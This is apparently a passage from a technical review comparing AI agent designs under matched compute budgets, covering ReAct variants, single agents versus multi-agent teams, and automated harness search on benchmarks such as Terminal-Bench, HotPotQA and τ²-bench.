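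Escalation doesn't fill the gap because it can call on stronger models. Retrying may also work less well for GPT-3.5, since Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found that weaker models more often produce wrong programs that pass the tests. LDB's design could therefore produce a real gain on the weaker model that the experiment wouldn't detect.

The gain from planning that Zhang, Xu and Chen measured on SWE-bench Verified gives some support to the idea that harder tasks are different.

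### ReAct variants on search and maths

Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, a student workshop paper at the ACL conference, compared similar techniques on tasks other than coding. The starting point was ReAct, a common agent design in which the model writes a thought, takes an action with a tool, reads the result and repeats. Every agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with at most seven tool steps per run. Simhadri tested four additions:

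- Majority voting takes a vote over three ReAct runs. On HotPotQA, where correct answers can differ in wording, a model call groups equivalent answers first.
- CoT-SC also runs ReAct three times, but a further model call reads all three runs and writes the final answer.
- TCAR runs ReAct once, then makes one call that reviews the run and may correct the answer. It can't use any tools to find new evidence.
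- Reflexion runs ReAct up to seven times, with a critique and a new plan after each failure.

HotPotQA questions typically need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Kapoor and colleagues also used HotPotQA when they tried to optimize accuracy and cost together. FEVER tests whether a system can judge if the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. GSM8K consists of maths problems, and the only tool provided for them was a calculator. Simhadri ran everything with three random seeds, using 500 tasks per seed for HotPotQA and FEVER and 1,015 for GSM8K. The table gives accuracy with its standard deviation across seeds, then the mean number of tokens per task.

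| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3 ± 2.2%; 9,162 | 62.2 ± 4.1%; 3,508 | 75.7 ± 0.4%; 3,720 |
| TCAR | 39.2 ± 2.3%; 12,399 | 63.7 ± 3.7%; 5,996 | 85.9 ± 0.2%; 4,752 |
| Majority voting | 44.4 ± 3.8%; 27,846 | 63.3 ± 5.5%; 10,752 | 79.2 ± 1.2%; 11,434 |
| CoT-SC | 42.8 ± 4.2%; 35,398 | 66.7 ± 1.6%; 15,037 | 87.7 ± 0.1%; 13,945 |
| Reflexion | 46.0 ± 1.4%; 46,567 | 78.4 ± 2.4%; 18,715 | 84.7 ± 0.5%; 5,676 |

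The agents never worked under a token limit. Simhadri drew the budget curves afterwards by sorting each method's tasks from fewest tokens used to most, adding tasks until the budget ran out, and calculating accuracy on those tasks. Nobody knows in advance which tasks will use few tokens, and those tasks are often easy, so the curves don't predict how an agent would do under a real limit, and the averages in the table are a safer guide.

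The GSM8K results show the separate effects of two ways of spending compute, making more runs and adding a call that reads finished work. Going from one run to three added 3.5 points without a reading call (ReAct to majority voting) and 1.8 points with one (TCAR to CoT-SC). The reading call added 10.2 points to a single run and 8.5 to three. Simhadri credits the gains partly to independent lines of reasoning, but the reading call seems to account for most of them.

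TCAR also beat majority voting, one of the simple baselines, by 6.7 points with less than half the tokens. This gain came from the agent's design, and it is a counterexample to the view that having a model review its own work is just a way of retrying that uses more tokens.

However, Simhadri turned off the model's built-in reasoning and limited each reply to 512 tokens. ReAct's 75.7% is about what PaLM-540B reached in 2022 by voting over 40 answers, so this setup probably lowered the newer model's accuracy. The review call may have helped mainly by letting the model reason at greater length, in which case a longer first answer might work just as well.

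The Reflexion results need much more caution. After each attempt, Simhadri's software compared the answer with the correct one and stopped the agent if they matched, but an agent in use has no answer key. Simhadri says this makes both the accuracy and the cost optimistic.

The problem is worst on FEVER, which has only three possible answers. If an agent guessed at random up to seven times and the software stopped it at the first correct guess, it would score 94%. Reflexion's 16-point lead over ReAct therefore can't be credited to its critiques. A fair baseline would be up to seven plain ReAct runs with the same stopping rule, which Simhadri didn't test. On GSM8K, Reflexion scored slightly below TCAR and used more tokens, even though it had the answer key.

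Reflexion used many of its tokens on tasks it never solved. In the one seed that Simhadri examined closely, the median FEVER task took about 5,100 tokens and the mean was about 16,700. The agent solved only 24% of the tasks in the top tenth by token use. It used up its attempts in all 97 high-token failures and kept giving the same answer in 84 of them. Reflexion solved 40 FEVER tasks that no other method solved, but it was also the only method that could check its answers against the answer key.

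On HotPotQA, Simhadri describes the two methods that use three runs as even more compute-intensive than Reflexion, but the token counts show the opposite. Without an answer key, majority voting used about 3,100 extra tokens for each point it gained over ReAct, compared with about 4,900 for Reflexion. Their ranking by accuracy is uncertain because the standard deviations across three seeds were as high as four points.

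Reviewing a finished run did little on this benchmark. Simhadri read a sample of failed runs and found that the agent had usually searched repeatedly without finding the facts it needed, or had made them up. A reviewer that can't search can't supply missing facts. TCAR scored 39.2% with 12,399 tokens per task, and a random mixture of plain ReAct and majority voting would score about 39.4% with the same number of tokens.

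## Multi-agent systems under equal token budgets

A multi-agent system divides a task among several model instances, each with its own context, that pass text to one another. The instances often share a model and differ only in their instructions, so that one plans while others search, calculate or criticise. Replacing one agent with such a team also uses much more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the team design.

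Suppose that five agents debate a question for three rounds. They make 15 model calls where a single agent might make one, and from the second round on each of them also reads what the other four wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a proposed standard for comparing such systems, works out how many independent answers the same tokens would buy. For K agents and T rounds, the number is

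k = KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one plain call, and the prompt makes up the rest. With a 600-token prompt and a 200-token answer, r is 0.25 and the debate costs as much as 25 independent answers. If the agents reread every earlier round instead of just the last one, it costs as much as 34.

### Coordination, samples and reasoning

The tokens a multi-agent team uses can raise accuracy in three ways: the team samples several answers, it reasons at greater length in total, and its agents may coordinate by making good use of what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a system as coordinating only if at least one model call reads the output of another line of work, which excludes both a vote over separate answers and one long chain of reasoning. Only coordination is a gain from the multi-agent design, because a single agent can get the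 other two benefits by using more tokens.

The gain over a single call then splits into three parts:

team − one call = [vote of K − one call] + [vote of k − vote of K] + [team − vote of k]

The first part is the effect of having K answers, the second is the effect of spending the rest of the team's tokens on more answers, and the third is the gain or loss from coordination compared with voting on the same token budget. None of these parts isolates the effect of longer reasoning, so that requires a separate baseline, a single agent with a larger thinking budget.

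Results by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, show why the gain from voting should be separated from the gain from debate. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single run scored 67.0%, a two-round debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a vote over the debaters' opening answers, given before they read each other's, scored 74.7%. The debate therefore beat the single run by 4.5 points but lowered the team's accuracy by about 3 points from the opening vote. The vote used fewer tokens than the debate and still scored higher, which is enough to rule out a gain over voting. If the debate had scored higher, crediting it with a gain would have required a baseline with at least as many tokens.

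### One agent against five team designs

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put a common limit on reasoning. Each system got a budget of thinking tokens, which covers intermediate reasoning and leaves out prompts and final answers. The single agent could use all of it in one call, while the agents in a team had to share it. There were five teams:

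- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into steps, workers take the steps in order, and a last call combines the results.
- Subtask-parallel: workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- Parallel-roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all get the whole question.
- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- Ensemble: several workers answer independently and a judge picks one of the answers.

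Tran and Kiela took questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks where the answer depends on linking several facts. From MuSiQue, they used only the questions that need four steps. They tested Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table gives the mean percent accuracy over the eight model-benchmark pairs.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel-roles | Debate | Ensemble |
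|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, four of the five teams did better than the single agent, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because no system can reason usefully with so few tokens. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the highest average. Its lead over the best team peaks at 3 points with 1,000 tokens and shrinks to 0.3 with 10,000.

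The systems in the near-tie at the bottom of the table used different amounts of compute, because the budget was a ceiling they didn't have to reach. On MuSiQue with a 10,000-token ceiling, Qwen3 as a single agent used 1,462 thinking tokens on average and scored 27.1%. Debate used 4,465 and scored 24.4%, and the ensemble used 6,230 and scored 24.5%.

The Gemini results are harder to interpret because Google's interface treats the thinking budget as guidance and reports token counts that don't match the reasoning it shows. With a ceiling of 10,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 1,687 thinking tokens per question as a single agent but displayed only about 360 tokens of text. Tran and Kiela could therefore match only the budgets they requested. They also tried a prompt that has the single agent work through ambiguities before it answers. This raised Flash from 33.8% to 36.9% on MuSiQue at the largest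 budget but didn't consistently help the open models.

Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent was best or statistically tied at every budget above 100 tokens. This slightly overstates their results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 500 tokens, the sequential team scored 66.0% on FRAMES, against 60.0% for the single agent. On MuSiQue with 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8%, the single agent 42.8%, and the single agent with the longer prompt 43.6%. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. But on MuSiQue, debate used 6,615 thinking tokens by Google's count and the plain single agent used 1,522, so debate's lead may come just from more reasoning.

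There is also a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team would produce from C. Since M is derived from C, it can't contain more information about Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of C can't do worse than the team, because it could write the messages itself and then answer as the team would. Real models are not ideal readers, though. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, they often improve with extra computation on the same information, and the inequality doesn't determine whether debating or voting uses that computation better.

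The argument also fails if the single agent uses its context badly. It shows that the messages can't be better than the full context C, but they may well be better than the part of C that a model manages to use. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3 on MuSiQue by damaging the text the model worked from, under a fixed budget of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still outperformed the sequential team. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol produced a similar but weaker reversal.

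With plain deletion, however, the single agent kept a small edge even at the heaviest level, and it stayed ahead at every level when the damage was irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Of the four kinds of damage, irrelevant sentences are probably the closest to what an agent meets in a long search, while few real contexts have 70% of their words scrambled. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the exception is common.

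### The 45% rule

Tran and Kiela's questions involve no tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested tool-using agents in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), with 260 configurations covering six benchmarks and nine models from three families. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, a centralized team under an orchestrator, a decentralized team whose members message each other, and a hybrid of the last two. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), explains that comparing these designs lets the researchers trace differences to particular ways of coordinating, such as having an orchestrator.

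Their regression predicts a system's score from several variables, including the single agent's score and the number of agents. Adding agents has a small positive effect (a coefficient of 0.040), which shrinks as the single agent's score rises (an interaction of −0.236). The effect reaches zero when the single agent scores 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 on the regression's standardized scale, or about 45% accuracy. The resulting rule is to add agents only if a single agent scores below 45%. In a check on 16 pairs of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent for 15 of them.

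Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, describe weaknesses in this evidence. The interaction is no longer statistically significant after correcting for related observations, and Kim and colleagues themselves present the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal law. Each of the 16 checks used only 20 tasks and took the best of four teams. Taking the best of four makes a lucky high score more likely, so the gains below 45% are less convincing than the losses above it.

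The token budgets were also only loosely equal. Kim and colleagues report a matched average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the single agent took an average of 7.2 turns and the centralized team took 27.7. The team therefore had about 170 tokens per turn and the single agent about 670, so the team may have lost partly because its agents had too few tokens per turn to reason well.

The kind of task also mattered. An early version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covered financial reasoning, web navigation, game planning and workflow execution. Yang and Shi report that coordination helped most on tasks that break down into parts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise lists retrieval that can run in parallel among the cases where teams did better, in contrast to planning that must be done step by step. Google Research warns in its summary for general readers, *Towards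 a science of scaling agent systems*, that adding agents can lower performance when the team doesn't suit the task.

### Agents that serve customers

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule with a stricter budget. They used τ²-bench, which puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent has to follow a written policy, and its score depends mainly on whether the company's database or the customer's device ends up in the right state. They compared a single agent with a centralized team of three agents running the same model as the single agent. An orchestrator planned and handled the conversation, a database agent operated the tools, and a policy advisor looked up relevant rules when asked.

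They set the ceiling separately for each pair of model and domain, in four steps:

1. Run the single agent without a limit on 50 tasks, three times each.
2. Find the number of completion tokens (everything the model writes, including hidden reasoning) that three quarters of those conversations stayed within.
3. Give the team four times that number for each conversation, shared among its members.
4. Check the remaining allowance before every call, tell the team to wrap up when it runs low, and end the conversation when it runs out.

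The team therefore had the larger budget. It still did worse in 12 of the 13 pairs that passed the mechanical checks and tied in the other. In the main analysis, which used 12 of these pairs, the weighted mean loss was 28 points (confidence interval 12 to 44). The largest loss was on telecom with Gemini 3 Flash, where accuracy fell from 91.3% to 10.7%. Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the average loss. When Yang and Shi gave both systems the same ceiling on two other pairs, the team trailed by 27 and 24 points and ran out of tokens in 98% of its conversations.

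Because such a tight token ceiling could hide a benefit, they removed it for the three pairs where the single agent scored lowest. They also built a single agent that runs the team's planning and review cycle in one context, under the team's token ceiling. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| System | GPT-5 nano, airline | GPT-5 nano, telecom | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
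| Single agent | 42.7 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Team with ceiling | 45.3 | 19.3 | 12.0 |
| Team without ceiling | 44.0 | 22.7 | 34.7 |
| Single agent with planning and review | 45.3 | 27.3 | 36.0 |

Without a ceiling, the team on Flash-Lite matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many completion tokens in the median conversation. The planning agent matched the single agent under the ceiling, so the planning steps didn't cause the capped team's loss. On this pair, the loss came from dividing up the work, or from a defect in how Yang and Shi had divided it.

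In Yang and Shi's experiment, the orchestrator was never given the definitions of the database agent's tools, and only 25% of its orders to change a record went through exactly as issued, far below the 90% required by their preregistered plan. Providing the definitions raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix. The 28-point loss is therefore evidence about one team of agents with a badly informed orchestrator, and a better-built team might lose much less.

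The 45% rule predicted gains on the two telecom pairs in the table, but the team with a ceiling lost 13 and 22 points on them. Two cases are too few to refute the rule, and the estimated relation between the single agent's ability and the team's gain was too uncertain to settle whether it holds. The only clear gain in the study was 10 points, on airline with GPT-5 nano, and it appeared only when a different model played the customer.

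### Debate with irrelevant messages

A comparison at equal budgets doesn't show whether agents benefit from what the others write or merely from having more text to respond to. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a placebo debate, in which each message from a peer comes from a different question. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, debated for three rounds on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The real debate scored 56.7% and the placebo 55.0%, so relevant messages added at most 1.7 points over irrelevant ones in this run.

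A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens, while the real debate used 19,571. The interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate, which rules out a large benefit from debating but not a small one. The debaters influenced each other, mostly for the worse. They unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

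All the agents in that test saw the same question, so none had a fact that the others lacked. In a second task, each of five agents saw some shared evidence that pointed to a wrong answer and a few private clues that pointed to the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, which was above the 1.0% from a vote of 30 agents with about the same number of tokens, but below the 24.8% from the placebo debate and the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens. The debating agents had useful clues to share, but they mentioned all of them in only 6% of cases.

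The experiment used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger one may share evidence better. The experiment also couldn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because Llama 3.1 8B has no thinking mode and its answers used slightly fewer tokens than usual when the prompt asked for more thinking.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also examined the tables of nine published studies, including those of Tran and Kiela and of Kim and colleagues. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single call. In 53 of these, the team no longer led when the baseline could draw several samples, although most of those 53 initial leads were small enough to be noise. Teams trailed sampled or budget-matched baselines by 4.2 points on average, but trailed the baselines that explicitly matched a resource by only 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies are skeptical audits, so these averages don't describe multi-agent research as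 a whole.

### Time, separate contexts and very large tasks

Developers also have reasons besides accuracy per token to use several agents. The most obvious is speed, which an equal-token comparison doesn't measure. If a task has four independent parts that take ten minutes each, one agent needs 40 minutes, while four agents can finish in little more than ten. If the four agents were as accurate as the single agent but used slightly more tokens, they would lose the comparison even though the user would get the result in about a quarter of the time.

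A multi-agent team saves time only when its agents work in parallel. The workers in Tran and Kiela's sequential team wait for one another, and in Yang and Shi's team every tool call goes through the orchestrator. Each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one, whereas 25 independent answers for a vote can be generated at once. Speed is therefore a good reason to prefer a parallel team to one long-running agent, but not to prefer a debate to a vote. PACE has a separate entry for elapsed time, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi didn't test parallel tool use.

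Separate contexts are a second reason. A sub-agent can read a long log and return a short summary, which keeps irrelevant lines out of the main agent's context. An equal-token comparison measures this benefit only to the extent that it makes answers more accurate, and only if the tasks contain enough clutter to cause mistakes. Tran and Kiela's experiments with damaged contexts come closest to such a test here.

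A budget that counts only output tokens misses the savings on input tokens. If a 40,000-token log stays in the main agent's context for 20 calls, that agent reads 800,000 tokens of log. If a sub-agent instead reads the log once and passes on 500 tokens, the total falls to about 50,000. Separating the agents also has a drawback, because an orchestrator may give instructions for tools it can't see, as Yang and Shi's did.

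Some tasks don't fit into one context window. The information argument for a single agent doesn't apply to them, because no agent can hold all of C at once. The fair baseline is one agent that works through the material piece by piece and keeps notes, using the same total number of tokens as the team. An equal-token comparison can measure the team's advantage over that baseline, but only on tasks of this size. The customer conversations and the questions from FRAMES, MuSiQue and MMLU-Pro all fit easily into one context window, so results on them are weak evidence about a team that has to rewrite a very large codebase.

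## Automated harness search against matched-budget baselines

People designed most of the agents compared so far, but software can also design them, as in the ADAS loop. In 2026, several groups had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite another agent's harness, using the scores and logs of earlier versions. Gains from such a search are harder to credit because the new harness may use more compute on every task, and the search itself also makes hundreds of attempts at the benchmark before it produces a result.

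Two simple alternatives could use the same resources as the search. The old harness could use the attempts to solve the tasks directly, and Wang and colleagues ran this comparison. The search could also generate designs at random and keep the best one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this on agents and in three other domains.

### Four ways to spend five attempts

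Wang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, such as compiling a program or repairing a database. All methods started from the same minimal harness, a model with only a shell, and had K attempts per task. In the main experiment, K was five.

- Parallel sampling makes K independent attempts with the initial harness and submits one of them.
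- Sequential refinement keeps the harness fixed and has the agent improve its solution from one attempt to the next, using feedback on the last one.
- Harness evolution has a meta-agent edit one shared harness after each round of attempts, using what happened on all the tasks.
- Harness scaling also edits the harness between attempts, but fits it to the individual task.

Of the four, only harness evolution produces something a developer can reuse on new tasks. The editing software came from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a method for evolving the harnesses of coding agents. One agent reads the logs and reports why each attempt failed or succeeded, and the meta-agent then changes the prompt, the tools, the memory or the code that runs between the model's steps. Wang and colleagues switched off the part of the method that searches outside sources for harnesses, since it could import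 designs already tuned to the benchmark.

The experiments all used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, under two conditions. In one, the method could use the benchmark's unit tests to see which attempts had passed. In the other, it had only feedback that the models generated themselves.

### Results on Terminal-Bench

Without unit tests, the initial harness averaged 68.2% over the three models, parallel sampling 72.3% and harness evolution 67.4%. With unit tests, the initial harness averaged 67.6%, parallel sampling 82.0% and harness evolution 69.7%. With tests, harness evolution had an observed gain of 2.1 points, while parallel sampling, the matched-budget baseline, gained 14.4 points, so the design gain was −12.3 points.

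The results for Opus 4.6 include a repeat with ten attempts. The table shows pass@1 in percent and, in brackets, the share of tasks that at least one of the K attempts solved.

| Method (Opus 4.6) | No tests, K = 5 | No tests, K = 10 | With tests, K = 5 | With tests, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 69.9 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 68.5 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 73.6 | 84.8 (84.8) | 88.7 (88.7) |
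| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 71.6 | 83.1 (90.4) | 89.6 (93.1) |
| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 71.9 | 73.0 (83.2) | 73.6 (86.5) |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 73.6 | 83.1 (89.9) | 90.5 (94.4) |

Harness scaling did about as well as the simple methods on this model. Its lead over parallel sampling without tests was 1.3 points, roughly one task, and that lead disappeared with ten attempts. Doubling the budget helped only when there were unit tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' own feedback being too noisy to guide a longer search.

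The −12.3 is misleading, though, because the two methods used the tests for different things. Parallel sampling used them to pick which answer the benchmark scored, so one success in five attempts was enough. Harness evolution used them to improve the harness, but its pass@1 still depended on single attempts. If any success among five attempts counts for both methods, the gap on Opus 4.6 shrinks from 11.8 points to 1.6. Most of the gap therefore comes from having the tests when choosing an answer, and many deployed agents don't have them.

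Even so, the evolved harness solved slightly fewer tasks than plain retries. The condition without tests doesn't have this problem, and there parallel sampling beat harness evolution by 4.9 points on average.

Both conditions are still limited to the 89 tasks. Comparing five retries with five rounds of evolution makes sense for a developer who only needs those tasks solved. A developer who wants a harness for the next thousand tasks would run the search once and then attempt each task once, while parallel sampling would need up to five attempts per task. The evolved harness could be worth having even if it lost to parallel sampling on the original 89, but it would have to beat the old harness on new tasks.

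### Held-out tasks

Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the evolved harnesses and 34 for the final score. They gave the old and new harnesses one attempt per task, without using unit tests to choose an answer. Both harnesses averaged 63.2%. With the new harness, Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. With a budget of ten, Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points.

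This is the most useful result for a crediting decision because it compares the harnesses as a developer would use them. But a sample of 34 tasks is too small to rule out a modest gain. If the change in success rate between harnesses has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, the standard error of the average change is 0.3/√34, or about 5 points, for one model. For the average of three models, it is about 3 points if their errors are independent. A true gain of four or five points could easily show up as zero.

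Wang and colleagues say the flat held-out result contrasts sharply with the gains on tasks the search had seen, and they interpret it as a sign of severe overfitting. The average gain on seen tasks was only 2.1 points, so a held-out gain of zero is well within the noise. The ten-attempt runs on Opus 4.6 are better evidence of overfitting, with a gain of 5.1 points on seen tasks and none on held-out ones.

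In harness scaling, the meta-agent often wrote the solution to a particular task into the prompt. For a task about counting the tokens in a dataset, it added the names of the dataset's columns and the correct way of counting. Such notes can't help on other tasks, and they didn't always work on the same one. The agent passed in rounds two, four and five but failed in round three, when a fix was already in place. When an agent fails once and then passes, a retry without the edit may have passed too.

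Harness evolution mostly made more general edits. It added instructions to produce output early and to copy fragile files before changing them, and code that stopped the agent from finishing without checking its work. These look like sensible rules that a capable model already follows, which would explain a near-zero gain even without overfitting.

### What the attempt budget leaves out

Methods given the same number of attempts can still use different numbers of tokens. Wang and colleagues did not count the tokens used to edit the harness, on the grounds that editing uses very few compared with a new attempt and that counting them would only make harness evolution look worse.

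The configuration supports this for harness evolution. It allowed up to 300 model turns for each task attempt, 500 for an edit, and 25 for analyzing each task's logs. One round over 89 tasks could therefore use 26,700 turns on the tasks and 2,725 on analysis and editing, about a tenth as much. Actual use will differ from these limits, but the omission is unlikely to change which method won. Harness scaling makes edits for one task at a time, so their share could be much larger. Its narrow leads on Opus 4.6 would then have taken more compute than the table shows.

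Such omissions are common in work on harness search. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) limits the finished agent's budget for each task but doesn't count the computation used by the model that builds the harness. *HERO* (2026), a paper on generating programs, stops its harness search after a set number of attempts.

### The case for Meta-Harness

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to search for harnesses and to score them, the practice that Wang and colleagues criticise. Meta-Harness gives a coding agent, Claude Code, a folder with the code, scores and logs of every earlier candidate, and the agent chooses what to read before it writes the next one. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses.

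They had defended using the same tasks for search and evaluation in their March 2026 paper, four months before the critique. They treated Terminal-Bench as a discovery problem, where the aim is to find a harness that does well on this particular hard benchmark, and noted that other teams publicly tune their agents on it too. The benchmark is also small and expensive, so setting tasks aside would have weakened the signal for the search. To check for overfitting, they read the evolved code and searched it for task-specific strings. Neither their team nor the one behind *Agentic Harness Engineering* seems to have published a direct reply to the critique.

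These reasons justify reporting a leaderboard score, but they don't show that the harness is better at anything else. With Opus 4.6, the harness scored 76.4% and Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses the search started from, scored 74.7%, a difference of about one and a half tasks. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the harness scored 37.6% and Terminus-KIRA scored 33.7%. Lee and colleagues ran no retry baseline on this benchmark.

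The other experiments used held-out data and are much stronger evidence. One task was text classification, which involved predicting a disease from symptoms, criminal charges from a case description, or the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The chosen harness scored 48.6% on held-out examples, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed method, and 40.8% for putting all the labelled examples in the prompt. The chosen harness added about 11,400 tokens of context, while ACE added 50,800 and the full set of examples added 12,300, so a longer prompt can't explain the gain. On nine other datasets, the harness averaged 73.1% and ACE averaged 70.2%.

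Lee and colleagues also included a Best-of-N control for the search, in which the same coding agent wrote independent candidates from the starting harness without access to earlier results. The control evaluated as many candidates as the full method did. Its best candidate scored 44.2% on the search examples, compared with 56.7% for the best from Meta-Harness, so in this case learning from earlier attempts did improve on random sampling. However, the control matches only the number of evaluations, and a coding agent that reads dozens of old files before each proposal uses far more tokens.

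A third experiment, on olympiad maths, had the harness look up similar solved problems. The evolved version raised accuracy by 4.7 points on average across five models. An ordinary keyword search over the same collection raised it by 3.4, so the evolved design added 1.3 points.

### Giving the old harness many more attempts

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) reran Meta-Harness and compared the old and new harnesses at up to 128 attempts per task, to test whether the new harness solves tasks that the old one never solves or solves the same tasks more often.

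On LawBench, the criminal-charges dataset, most of the new harness's gain came from cases the old harness could already solve, which the new one solved more often. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the new harness led by 25.14 points at pass@1 but by only 3.00 at pass@64. The old harness solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. The new one solved 49 of those and 7 others, and the 49 shared cases accounted for 21.02 points of the pass@1 gain.

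The gain at pass@1 still counts, because there is no verifier here to pick the right verdict out of 64. The experiment lacks a baseline that votes over several answers from the old harness, which would show how much of the 25 points simple voting could recover with the same compute.

HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions provide a clearer example of a design gain. Both harnesses could make at most four model calls and two searches per question. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness used its second search to repeat the question and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The new one searched for the name the first search had found. It reached the article in 125 of its attempts and answered correctly in 122. Retrying the old harness more times would not have helped here because every attempt made the same mistake.

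The benefit was smaller on hard questions. With Qwen3-8B, the old harness solved 70.73% of them at pass@128, and the two evolved harnesses solved between 70.73% and 73.17%. The old harness with a model four times as large solved 78.05%. Rerunning the search with more hard questions made success more frequent but left pass@128 at 73.17%. On hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, the evolved harnesses raised pass@128 from 82.54% to between 88.89% and 92.06%. Setting the model's reasoning effort to high without changing the harness also gave 92.06%.

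Kim and colleagues then tested the search's text classification harness on three new datasets. At pass@1 it was slightly ahead on two of them, and at pass@64 it was behind on all three, by 6 to 11 points. A likely reason is a rule in the code that chooses a prompt allowing several labels per answer whenever a dataset has at least 30 short labels. This suits criminal cases with more than one charge, but Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, requires exactly one label. The rule isn't tied to any single example, and a search for leaked task names would not have found it.

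### Searching at random instead

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether elaborate search methods do better than very simple ones on the same search budget. Their main baseline sends a language model the same prompt many times, so no program builds on an earlier one, then runs all the programs and keeps the one with the best score. A second baseline works in rounds, adding a few programs from the previous round to the prompt at random, regardless of their scores.

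The agent-design experiment compared random sampling with ADAS and with ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs. The agents had to solve problems from AIME, an American school maths competition with 30 questions a year, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano and at most ten calls per question. The 2024 competition was the validation set and the 2025 one the test set, and each agent answered every question three times. ADAS ran for 30 generations with up to 90 evaluations, ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 agents, and random sampling evaluated 50.

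Random sampling had the best validation score of the three. All three then dropped by more than 10 points on the test set and finished below a plain majority vote, which requires no search. A vote over ten answers matches the maximum number of calls a discovered agent could make, so it is also a matched-budget baseline in the sense used here, and none of the three searches produced a design gain over it.

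The vote itself fell by about 5 points between the two years, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. That leaves at least 5 points of the drop to explain, and luck during selection could account for them. According to Gideoni and colleagues, more than 60 evaluations per question would bring the standard deviation of an agent's accuracy down to 0.5 points. Since the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, it is about

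0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points

with three evaluations. Now suppose that a search produces 50 equally good agents. The highest of 50 normally distributed scores lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would look about 5 points better than it is. This is only a rough estimate, since real candidates differ in quality and in how noisy they are, but it is about the right size.

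Gideoni and colleagues reran the selected agents with ten evaluations per question as a check. The validation scores of all the discovered agents fell, and random sampling lost its lead. In a comparison of single runs, ShinkaEvolve's agent beat the randomly sampled one with probability 0.49.

The comparison between search methods wasn't perfectly even. Random sampling used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its agents, ShinkaEvolve used a mixture of three models, and ADAS used the older GPT-4o. ADAS did worse with Gemini 2.5 Pro, often because its agents crashed. AIME also suits voting, since every answer is a whole number. The result would probably have been different on MGSM, where ADAS led a five-answer vote by 25 points.

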